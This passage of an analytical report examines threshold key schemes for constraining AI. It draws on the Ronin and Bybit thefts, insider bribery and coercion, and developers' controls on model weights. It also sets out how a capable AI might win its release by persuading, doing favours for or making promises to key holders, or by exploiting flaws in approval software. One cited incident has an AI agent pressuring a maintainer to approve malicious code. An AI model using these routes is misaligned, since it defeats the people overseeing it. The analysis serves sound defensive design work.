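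Relying on an AI can also make a threshold less protective. If five of seven officers use the same AI system, one error or one malicious instruction hidden in the rule file can mislead all five, much as Safe's website misled all of Bybit's signers. Using systems from different developers should reduce this risk, though those systems may have learned from similar data and will all read the same file. Relying on an AI is worst when the adviser is the AI that the rules are meant to constrain, or a copy of it. Officers with no other way to understand a proposed rule would then be letting the AI decide its own limits, even though they still held the keys.

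Holders can use AI advice more safely if it can delay an approval but never replace one. In Syed and colleagues' design, an automatic alert can pause a request, but the absence of an alert does not count as permission. If the holders have no other basis for their decision, however, this does not protect against an adviser that wrongly recommends a rule.

Holders can also ask for advice they can check. If an AI reports that the vehicle will hit a person who steps out 5 metres ahead, the officer can test the claim with a dummy in an empty yard, without trusting the AI. The officer has no comparable test for an assurance that the rule is safe. An AI that reports no dangerous cases may have missed one, or found one and left it out.

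## How do insiders, bribery and coercion defeat shared custody?

Key holders sometimes approve a request they fully understand because somebody has paid or threatened them. In other cases, one company controls enough keys to meet the threshold, so an attacker can ignore the other holders. A threshold scheme requires a set number of keys, but its strength depends on how many separate people or organisations an attacker must compromise to get them.

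### The Ronin bridge

Ronin is a blockchain that the Vietnamese company Sky Mavis built for its video game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum through a bridge, which released deposits when five of nine validators signed. Each validator was a computer with its own signing key, so a thief appeared to need five separate keys.

On 23 March 2022, thieves obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Trend Micro's *Hacker Steals Over $600M in Crypto From Axie Infinity’s Ronin Network* (2022) valued the loss at about $625 million. Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, explains that Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself. The attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee through spear phishing, which uses fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person, then got into the company's systems and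 reached all four validators.

The fifth validator belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge in users and asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions. Axie DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist, which let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Three months later, the attackers used it to get Axie DAO's signature through a Sky Mavis server.

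The post-mortem lists all five private keys as captured, but for the fifth, Axie DAO's, it describes only how the attackers got a signature. If they never copied that key, rotating it beforehand would probably not have helped, because the server could have requested signatures from the new key too.

Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. It then raised the threshold from five to eight of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the company had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. Under the new threshold, all withdrawals stop if any two validators are missing, compared with five before.

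The same notice calls the small number of validators the root cause, and Sky Mavis planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. This diagnosis seems incomplete. More validators help if separate organisations run them. But in a network with 100 validators and a threshold of 51, a thief would still have to break into only one company if that company ran 45 validators and had leftover permission to sign for six more.

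### What independence is worth

Suppose a 3-of-5 scheme protects a signing key, and each holder has a 10% chance of falling under an attacker's control. If these chances are independent, the scheme fails when three or more holders fall:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is about 0.0086, which makes the scheme nearly twelve times safer than a single holder. Now add a 5% chance of a common cause that captures everyone at once. The scheme fails either through the common cause or, in the other 95% of cases, through separate failures:

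0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

The risk is now almost seven times as high, and most of it comes from the common cause. This changes which improvements are worth making.

| Scheme | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 3-of-5, with a 10% risk for each holder and a 5% common cause | 0.058 |
| The same, but with each holder's own risk halved to 5% | 0.051 |
| The same, but with nine holders and a threshold of five | 0.051 |
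| The same, but with the common cause halved to 2.5% | 0.033 |

The percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates for real key holders. But adding holders or choosing more reliable ones can't bring the total risk below the chance of the common cause, as with Bybit's shared website.

The same arithmetic shows how little protection Ronin's nine keys gave. If each key has a 10% risk of compromise and the risks are fully independent, a 5-of-9 scheme fails with probability 0.0009. But Sky Mavis held four of the keys. If the company is treated as a single target with a 10% risk, an attacker who gets into it needs only one of the other five validators, and the probability rises to 0.041. Once the leftover permission supplies the fifth signature, the probability is 0.1, the same as for a single key.

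### Bribery

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to steal customer data (*Protecting Our Customers*, 2025). A small group of insiders copied the records of less than 1% of its monthly users, according to a company statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*. The criminals wanted a list of people they could contact while pretending to be Coinbase. They also demanded $20 million to keep quiet, which Coinbase refused to pay. Fortune (2025) reported that the breach could cost the company between $180 million and $400 million.

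The Coinbase case shows how small a bribe can be compared with what the criminals hope to gain. The agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White, so a bribe of ten years' pay would have cost less than 0.25% of the ransom demanded. The case doesn't show that anyone could bribe a quorum of signers, because the agents had access to data but held no signing keys, and Coinbase stated that the breach exposed no passwords, private keys or funds. Senior officials at a regulator earn far more than the agents and have more to lose, but a licence for a large AI data centre could also be worth much more than a list of customers.

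Shared custody makes bribery riskier, because the briber has to approach several people and any of them may report it. If each holder has a 30% chance of reporting an offer, the chance that nobody reports is 34% when the briber approaches three holders and 17% when the briber approaches five.

This works only if people report what they see and somebody acts on it. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a study for managers of nuclear sites, cites research on employees who sabotaged their organisations' computer systems. In 97% of cases, the saboteur's behaviour had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand, but the organisation had ignored it.

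### Physical coercion

Criminals also use violence to make people transfer cryptocurrency, in what the industry calls "wrench attacks". CertiK (2026) verified 52 of these worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same months of 2025. France had 33 of the 52, but its interior minister reported 77 for the same period. CertiK counts only public cases it can verify independently, so it may miss more than half of attacks even in a country where they get a lot of attention. Many victims never go to the police.

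Estimates of the money involved differ even more. CertiK's total of $124 million includes unpaid ransom demands. The analytics company Chainalysis counted just over $30 million that attackers received, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). Chainalysis also found that 26% of attempts led to a payment, down from 49% in 2025 and 67% in 2024. It attributes the fall to a wave of less selective attacks in France, not to better defences.

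We can't estimate the risk to a regulator's key holders from these figures. CertiK's categories don't separate people who could move the money alone from people who shared control of it, and neither company's figures include the number of people at risk. CertiK also sells security services to wealthy holders, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. Still, the counts leave little doubt that criminals will use violence against people whose approval is valuable.

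Attackers often threaten a key holder's relatives instead of the holder. In April 2026, intruders in north-west France tied up a mother, her two children and two grandparents for hours and forced a transfer of about $820,000. Chainalysis estimates that attackers targeted family members or acquaintances in 25% to 30% of cases by early 2026.

Shared custody should make a captive less useful to a kidnapper, because one person can't move the money alone, but kidnappers can take more than one family hostage. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to act together to open the vault. The thieves came to the managers' homes dressed as police officers, took both families hostage, and left the bank with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with helping willingly, and it took a trial to acquit him. A device that checks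 only signatures can't distinguish a coerced signature from a willing one.

Bribery can also lead to coercion, because someone without a key can sell information that puts key holders in danger. In 2024, a French tax official allegedly stole files that included the addresses and holdings of wealthy cryptocurrency holders and sold them to criminals. Chainalysis considers this leak the most likely cause of the recent attacks in France.

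### What several holders can have in common

The Northern Bank thieves had to coerce each manager separately. An attacker who finds a common cause can save most of that work.

| Common cause | How it reaches several holders | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | One intruder or one manager can reach every key the staff hold | Sky Mavis's four validators |
| Government | A court order or secret pressure can bind every holder in the country | A scheme whose holders all live in one capital |
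| Vendor | Faulty or hostile software misleads everyone who uses it | The wallet website in the Bybit theft |
| Adviser | Holders rely on the same expert or AI system | Officers who all read one AI's summary of a rule |
| Ideology | A shared belief outweighs loyalty to the scheme | Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards |

In 1984, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. Her security staff brought in extra guards but concentrated on attacks from outside, according to Bunn and Sagan. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because singling out one community would have undermined her claim to be secular. Two of her Sikh guards, a long-standing favourite and a recent recruit, then killed her together.

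Excluding everyone of one religion would have been unjust to the loyal guards, and key holders' beliefs are harder to identify than their religion. If five of seven holders became convinced that a rival country was about to overtake theirs in AI, they might loosen a safety rule out of patriotism, without any bribe, and would probably not think of themselves as corrupt.

People who run secure sites tend to discount conspiracies. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat, although conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database of insider cases. That figure is a share of recorded crimes at guarded sites, so it isn't the probability that a particular group of key holders will conspire. But a threshold scheme stops insiders who act alone, so conspiracies should make up a larger share of the attacks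 that still succeed.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is a two-person rule, which stops a lone insider and adds only some delay. However, a second signer can make the first less careful. Before an army officer killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, two offices of a US counter-terrorism task force each wrongly believed that the other was monitoring his emails to a suspected terrorist. Two signers who approve dozens of routine requests a week could easily make the same mistake, each assuming that the other has checked.

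Staff also suspend rules that get in their way. Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute that had two radiation detectors outside its vault, one American and one Russian. Work in the next building set off the more sensitive American detector every Thursday, so staff switched it off, and every insider knew that Thursday was the best day for a theft. Nobody can switch off a verifier's signature count for convenience, but key holders can still get round it by leaving their signing devices with a colleague when they go on holiday.

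Vetting can exclude people with obvious debts or dangerous connections, but it is much less useful against those who change after they are hired. No background check prevents someone from giving in to save their family. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. Vetting also invades holders' privacy and can create a new common cause of failure. If one government clears every holder, it will tend to choose people with similar backgrounds, and its files will list all their weaknesses in one place.

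Splitting keys across institutions deals with common causes more directly. No institution should hold t of the n keys, because it could then authorize an action alone, or n − t + 1, because it could then block one alone. In a 5-of-7 scheme, three holders can block an action, so each institution should hold at most two keys, which requires at least four institutions. Sky Mavis's four keys were within both limits for a 5-of-9 scheme, but the forgotten permission gave it the use of a fifth. Limits on keys must therefore count delegated permissions, which should expire automatically.

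Spreading the institutions across several countries protects against pressure from a single government. It also makes every signing slower, and foreign holders may refuse to sign for diplomatic reasons unrelated to safety. Separation is weaker than it looks if all the institutions buy their signing software from one company.

A duress signal lets a key holder under threat raise a silent alarm. CertiK recommends emergency code words for families, and a designer could build a similar signal into the signing device. The holder would enter a second PIN that made the device sign with a different key, which the verifier would recognise as a call for help.

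The attacker mustn't notice the alarm, but a kidnapper who demands a speed limit of 60 km/h will notice if the vehicle stays at 10. Duress signals therefore work best with a delay before any approval takes effect, which CertiK also recommends for large transfers. But a delay slows emergency updates, and it may give kidnappers a reason to keep their hostages longer. In a Malaysian case in April 2026, kidnappers held a man for four days until his family paid. Some holders would be too frightened for their families to risk the second PIN, and holders who had taken a bribe would have no reason to use it.

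Keeping key holders' identities secret, as in *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, protects them and their families from kidnappers for as long as the secret lasts. But somebody has to pay the holders, supply their devices and keep a list of their names. The French tax case shows that one person with access to such a list can expose the people on it.

Secrecy also weakens public accountability, since outsiders can't check whether the holders are independent. An auditor could inspect the list of holders and publish only how many institutions and countries it covers. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the auditor then becomes another person worth bribing. A scheme could also keep the names secret but announce that no holder can act alone, which would discourage kidnappers.

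### What AI developers disclose

Leading AI developers already require several people to approve some sensitive actions. Most of what they disclose about these requirements concerns access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of stricter protections for more capable models, Anthropic describes "two-party control" of access to model weights. An employee who needs access must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time. The permission expires automatically, unlike the one that Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis. For code that protects the weights, Anthropic requires cryptographically signed changes and extra reviews of some of them. It also uses Claude, the model this code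 protects, to help review routine changes.

OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "multi-party approval" among the access controls for unreleased weights, alongside encryption and monitoring. According to an older OpenAI post, a service called AccessManager handled approvals at the time by sending each request to the approvers listed in a policy, and access expired after a set period.

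Both companies use cryptography, but their descriptions suggest that ordinary access-control software enforces the requirement for a second person's approval. A security key proves who is requesting access, and encryption protects stored files from someone who steals a disk. Neither requires two people to combine shares of a decryption key before the weights can be read. Someone who could rewrite the access policy, or take over the service that applies it, might therefore need no approvals.

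Shared custody is also weaker when more people are eligible to approve a request. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt and approval must come from two named people, the chance that both are corrupt is one in 10,000. If approval can come from any two of 50 such employees, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 9%. In its description, Anthropic doesn't specify how many people can act as the second party.

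Anthropic says its ASL-3 standard is not meant to stop insiders working for a state or "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore doesn't cover a conspiracy between two employees who are both entitled to request access. Anthropic does list the coercion of employees among the attacks it considered. In a separate announcement, it says its more than 100 security controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

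Relying on software for approvals becomes riskier as models get better at breaking into computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced stricter controls for the model, including isolated test environments and stronger encryption of its weights. Such a model could exploit a flaw in an approval service to bypass every approver, but that flaw wouldn't give it the missing shares of a split key. Splitting the key that encrypts the weights would protect only stored copies, though, because computers normally need the weights unencrypted to run the model.

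## Could a highly capable AI persuade enough key holders?

An AI that can't steal the missing shares of a key may still be able to talk to the people who hold them. People have long disagreed about whether it could persuade enough of them, and until recently neither side had much evidence.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue that the danger is manageable. They describe people as a possible "side channel", a route that bypasses a security system. But they argue that even a highly capable persuader can fail, and that every attempt risks discovery. If a scheme splits a secret or requires several approvals, the AI has to succeed several times. In their worked example, an AI called AIvan tries to intercept a message while the defenders add one protection after another. They conclude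 that the defenders can reliably make AIvan's chance of success vanishingly small. They offer this as a hypothesis for engineers to test and accept that no defence will be perfect.

A published reply objects that the conclusion is unproven and that the safeguards RAND recommends already fail against ordinary people. For example, the Stuxnet worm reached computers that had no internet connection, and strong encryption doesn't help once an attacker has won over someone with the key. The reply calls requiring several people to agree one of the report's better points, but doubts that anyone can yet promise a tiny chance of failure.

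The disagreement is about how likely an AI is to persuade one key holder, how often it can try, and whether an argument that works on one holder also works on the next.

### The AI-box games

The first attempts to answer this question were role-plays. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, played an AI confined to a computer with one text channel. In each game, a volunteer played the "gatekeeper", who could let the AI out. They talked for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky offered to pay the gatekeeper if the AI stayed confined. He played one game for $10 in March and another for $20 in July, and both gatekeepers let the AI out.

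*AI-box experiment*, a wiki article, quotes Yudkowsky's account of three later games for larger sums, in which he won one and lost two. The gatekeeper who lost wrote afterward that he had ignored the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Another player, Tuxedage, won a game, then accepted the two challengers who offered the most money and lost to both.

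These few games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls them anecdotal. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge why a gatekeeper gave in. A human also played the AI, and was probably easier to resist than an AI far more capable than any person would be.

In other ways the rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up and must accept whatever test results the AI player reports. If the player says "here is a cure for cancer", the cure counts as real within the game. One commenter discussing the LessWrong post *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* said he would want to think about a real AI's arguments overnight and discuss them with other people, which the game forbids.

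The rules also give one gatekeeper sole control. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee, including one where the AI could talk to each member in secret and the members could report these conversations to one another. That version would have been fairly similar to a threshold scheme, but he left it to others to try.

### Experiments with real AI systems

Researchers can now test actual AI persuaders. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that a language model was more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade. The researchers planned for 750 quiz takers and 300 human persuaders, and some of the quiz questions were about events that had not happened yet. The human persuaders, however, were ordinary people recruited online.

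In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the AI against much stronger competition. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

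The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers and the 87 people who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were elite debaters, including four world champions, and they chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the first experiment, 43 debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

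| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points on average, and no individual human's estimated effect was that large. Coaching helped less than the table suggests. The 4.1-point lead comes from a comparison within the second experiment, and the equivalent lead before coaching was 6.0 points. The debaters' own improvement was about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

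The fourth experiment measured an action as well as an opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, tried to persuade them. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

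The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests a simple precaution, since a designer can limit the length and speed of an AI's messages to key holders. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as champion debaters who had prepared for weeks, so the precaution would only reduce its persuasiveness to the level of human experts.

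True and false claims were about equally persuasive. Participants' suspicion that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false (a correlation of 0.05).

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

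### From an opinion to a signature

These results show that an AI can out-argue skilled people in text, but they don't measure how likely a trained key holder is to sign something they are supposed to refuse. Participants risked nothing by moving a slider, and the money they donated came from a £1 bonus they had just received. A key holder who signs a forbidden rule may lose their career or go to prison, and the signature shows which key approved it.

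Unlike the participants, who had no reason to resist, key holders also have a duty before the conversation starts. They can decide in advance what evidence to demand and treat any unusual request as a warning. Knowledge may help a little, since the AI led the human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about their issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more.

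An average shift of 13 points could also leave every holder's decision unchanged. If a holder's agreement with "I should sign this" rises from 5 out of 100 to 18, the holder still refuses. But some people can shift much more than the average. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of these people may have had only mild objections, and a policy proposal is easier to accept than a breach of duty.

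Other differences make a key holder more vulnerable than a study participant. An AI that works with an officer every day has far more than 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The AI could also convince a conscientious officer that the duty to protect people requires a new rule. An officer who believed this would not feel that they were breaking a duty.

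Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees tried to check GPT-4's work during a problem-solving task. The harder they challenged its answers, the more intensely the model defended them. Their task was closer to a key holder's than a chat about politics is, because they were supposed to find mistakes before relying on the result. Walsh advises checking an AI's output outside the chat, which seems right for key holders too.

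The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes one case from outside the laboratory, in which an AI agent pressured a real software maintainer to approve malicious code and the maintainer refused.

### When requiring several holders helps

Nobody has measured the chance that an AI could persuade a trained holder, so any calculation has to use invented numbers. Such a calculation can still show when Vermeer and Heitzenrater would be right that extra holders make the AI less likely to succeed. The table assumes that the AI tries once to persuade each of five holders and that the outcomes are independent.

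| Chance of persuading each holder | Chance of persuading at least three of five | Chance of persuading all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0086 | 0.00001 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.17 |

If all five key holders must agree, the extra holders always help. In a 3-of-5 scheme, they help only if each holder is more likely to refuse than to agree. If the AI has a 50% chance of persuading each holder, the scheme is no safer than a single holder. At 70%, it is easier to defeat, because the AI can fail to persuade two holders and still succeed. RAND's argument therefore works well against a moderately persuasive AI. Against an extremely persuasive one, the kind RAND set out to address, a majority threshold could be less safe than a single holder. Requiring unanimity would avoid this problem, but it would let any one holder block a necessary change.

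### Repeated attempts

A small chance of failure can also become large if the AI keeps trying. Suppose each campaign against a 3-of-5 scheme succeeds with probability 0.0086, the figure for separate 10% risks in the earlier discussion of insiders. The probability that at least one of 100 independent campaigns succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0086)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.58

At one campaign a week, 100 campaigns would take about two years. A human briber would probably be in prison or out of money after 99 failures, but an AI with a permanent channel to the key holders might lose almost nothing by trying again.

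The formula treats campaigns as independent, which is unlikely with real people. Suppose that one person in ten will believe anything the AI tells them and the other nine will never give in. Then the first campaign succeeds only if at least three of the five holders are susceptible. If it fails, the next 99 fail too, and the total risk stays at 0.0086.

But suppose that every holder has a 10% chance of giving in to each campaign, and that those who give in stay persuaded. After seven campaigns, each holder has a 52% chance of having been persuaded, and the scheme is more likely than not to have failed. Under the formula, it would take 81 campaigns to reach that point.

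The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that opinions fade, which would slow this accumulation. But a signature can remain valid after the signer's opinion changes. If an officer signs a dangerous rule in March and regrets it in April, the AI may still be able to combine that signature with two more in June. A verifier that can reliably check dates can prevent this by accepting a rule only if all the approvals date from the same short period.

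#### Reporting

Reporting can reduce the risk dramatically. Suppose that each campaign either succeeds, leads to a report that ends all further attempts, or fails unnoticed.

| Chance that a campaign leads to a report | Chance that the AI succeeds within 100 campaigns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.02 |

The 10% row doesn't require very vigilant holders. If each of the five had only a 2% chance of reporting an attempt, at least one would do so in nearly 10% of campaigns. This supports RAND's emphasis on the risk of discovery. As with bribery, though, a report helps only if somebody acts on it, here by stopping the AI or cutting its contact with the holders. The holders also have to recognise an attempt, and months of useful, accurate advice may not seem like one, even if the AI means to use the trust it has earned.

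#### Contact and replacement

Limiting contact reduces the number of campaigns. With four a year instead of one a week, the formula gives a risk of about 3% a year. Limiting contact is practical for people who sign chip licences or speed limits, since they don't need to talk to the AI. It is much harder for the custodians of an encrypted AI, whose job is to read what it writes. It is also hard if the AI is a popular product that holders use at home, or that their colleagues and relatives use.

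Replacing holders lowers the risk if persuasion accumulates, because the AI must start over with each new holder. It raises the risk if some people are permanently susceptible and the rest are immune, because each new group gives the AI another chance to find three susceptible people. In that case, replacing all five after every campaign would raise the risk over 100 campaigns from 0.0086 back to 0.58. Replacement works best when it removes holders who show signs of having changed their minds, but this takes more attention than setting fixed terms.

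#### One argument for everyone

All of these calculations treat the holders as separate obstacles. An argument that convinces everyone who reads it would be a common cause, like a shared employer or a shared screen. Suppose each campaign has a 1% chance of finding such an argument, and the old chance of 0.0086 applies otherwise. The risk per campaign is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.0185

Over 100 campaigns, this comes to 0.85. Requiring all five holders to agree would lower it only to 0.63, because a universal argument would persuade all five as easily as a majority.

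Designers could choose key holders who think differently from one another, but the experiments offer only mild support for this approach. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI had a statistically significant persuasive advantage over humans on all ten policy issues and in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups they examined. This suggests that a panel with a mix of ages and political views may be less independent than it looks. Each conversation was different, though, so the results don't show that a single message would persuade everyone.

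When the holders discuss the AI's argument, one sceptic may find a flaw that the other four missed, but three convinced holders may persuade the sceptic more easily than the AI could. If holders recorded their first decisions separately before any discussion, an auditor could see whether the AI persuaded several people or whether one of them persuaded the rest.

### Money, favours and promises

An AI might also offer holders something in return, but there is even less evidence about whether this would work. The AI-box rules let the AI player offer imaginary rewards but not real ones, and participants in the donation experiment gave money away instead of receiving it.

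To bribe key holders with money, an AI would need funds it could spend and some way to transfer them. A constraint can restrict both. For example, a signed rule could stop the AI from making any payment that an accountant hasn't approved. Restricting payments is harder if the AI manages investments or runs a business, where large payments are routine. Even then, the AI has to pay several key holders, as a human briber would, and each payment may leave a record.

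An AI could do favours for key holders more easily than it could bribe them, and favours are harder to trace. It could give an officer excellent medical advice for a sick child, or do work that leads to a promotion, without mentioning a key. The officer may then feel grateful rather than guilty. A scheme could forbid holders to use the constrained AI for private purposes and require them to declare any help they receive from it. These rules would be reasonable for seven officers, but hard to enforce if the same AI is part of their phones, banks and hospitals.

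An AI can promise a fortune to five key holders as easily as to one, because it pays nothing until it is free. Shared custody therefore doesn't make bribery more expensive for the AI, as it does for a human briber, though somebody might still report the offer. The AI would struggle to make its promise credible, because once free it would no longer need the holder, and no court could make it pay. Even so, a holder who thought a promise of $100 million had a 1% chance of being kept might value it at $1 million, which could tempt someone who cared only about money and ignored the danger of releasing the AI.

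Holders who trust the AI to keep its word are also more likely to think it is safe to release, so the bribe and the argument reinforce each other. The reward doesn't have to be personal. An official who would report an offer of cash might listen to an offer to cure a disease or rescue the national economy, and might regard accepting it as public service. Christiano's prediction that people would free an AI that did productive work fits this case better than ordinary corruption. Rules against gifts don't cover such an offer, since the holder gains nothing that other citizens don't.

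### When the AI's argument is correct

Some arguments for release will be right. Suppose a fire breaks out in the warehouse and the AI asks for permission to drive at 30 km/h to move fuel away from the flames. If the request is honest and the route is clear, the officers should sign. A scheme needs human holders partly because nobody can write rules in advance for every case, so training them to refuse everything would defeat much of the purpose of having them.

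A key holder may be unable to tell a correct argument from a skilful false one. Yudkowsky wrote in his rules for the AI-box experiment that even if the AI player is portraying an honest AI, the gatekeeper has no way of knowing it.

A short calculation shows why the problem grows with the AI's ability. Suppose the holders start with a 10% belief that release is safe. If it is safe, the AI has a 90% chance of producing a convincing argument. If it is unsafe, a clumsy AI has only a 10% chance of doing so. After reading a convincing argument, the holders should raise their belief to

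(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If a more persuasive AI has a 90% chance of producing a convincing argument whether or not release is safe, the same formula gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81), or 10%. This is the probability the holders started with, so they have learned nothing about whether release is safe, however convincing the argument feels. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which suggests that this is a real difficulty with today's systems, at least for lay readers.

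How sure the holders should be before they sign also depends on how much harm a wrongful release would do. If it would do 100 times as much harm as a rightful release would do good, they should be more than 99% sure. An argument from the AI can hardly justify that much confidence on its own, but the AI can direct them to evidence that does. In the warehouse example, they can check a camera that the AI doesn't control or phone someone near the fire.

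Extra key holders help least when the AI gives them all the same false argument and they can't distinguish it from a correct one. Competent, honest holders should all accept a correct argument, as the designers intend, so they will accept this one for the same reasons. Five people who study the same text from the AI have little more to go on than one, but they are much more likely to discover that it is false if each checks a different fact without the AI's help.

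Holders could therefore agree in advance never to approve a release based on the AI's own argument, and to wait a fixed time and obtain outside evidence before approving one. This way they don't have to win a debate against a better debater, but they will sometimes refuse a correct request because the evidence came too late. For the fire, the officers could accept that risk and limit the damage by preparing a separate emergency permission that allows 30 km/h for ten minutes in an area a person has confirmed is empty. There is no comparable half-measure for decrypting an AI and giving someone a copy, so the waiting period has to apply to that decision even when the AI is telling the truth about the emergency.

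## Can the human key holders be removed?

Key holders can be bribed, threatened or persuaded. Designers could try to remove them by destroying the signing key, letting a program approve releases, allowing holders only to tighten rules, or giving the key shares to AI systems. Each option passes some of the holders' power to other people, who may be harder to identify.

### Destroying the signing key

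Suppose the warehouse company loads "limit 10 km/h, version 7" and then destroys the signing key. The controller will reject every later rule file, because nobody can sign one. The AI would then gain nothing by convincing all seven officers to change the rules. A controller that can't load new rules at all would give the same result, without the risk that somebody had kept a copy of the key.

Destroying the signing key works only if a rule stays in force without further signatures. If a regulator destroyed the key that signs chip licences, every chip would stop when its last licence ran out. In the Governable AI design, the developer's key would also have to be destroyed, and then nobody could fix a bug in the software.

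Mistakes in the rules would also become permanent. Wang and colleagues assume that people can write adequate rules, and they defend this assumption by noting that the rules can be updated. Without updates, they would have to assume that people can write rules covering every risk the system will ever meet. They offer no argument for this stronger claim, and they place the completeness of the rules outside their paper's scope.

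Even a good rule can go out of date. If a rule permanently limits how much computation a data centre may use to train an AI model, better algorithms could eventually make computations below that limit dangerous, as Aarne and Petrie warn. If algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years the rule would permit abilities that once required 1,024 times the limit.

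Destroying a key is worthwhile if its holders are more likely to misuse it than the rule is to contain a serious flaw. If holders had a 2% chance of misusing the key each year, the chance over ten years would be about 18%. A simple speed cap might have a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, so destroying its key would make sense. Rules about what an advanced AI may do are probably much more likely to contain one.

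The people who wrote the last rule keep their influence for as long as the controller is in use. Whoever can replace the controller also has power. The warehouse's owner could correct mistakes by replacing it with one that has a new public key, but a bribed purchasing manager could use the same method to change the rules, which the officers can no longer do.

### Letting a program decide

A program could approve a release whenever the AI's output passes a test. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes "vericoding", in which an AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. The proof checker needs only about 300 lines of Python, however complicated the proof is, so experts could examine every line. Tegmark reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Failures do little harm because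 the checker rejects any program without a valid proof.

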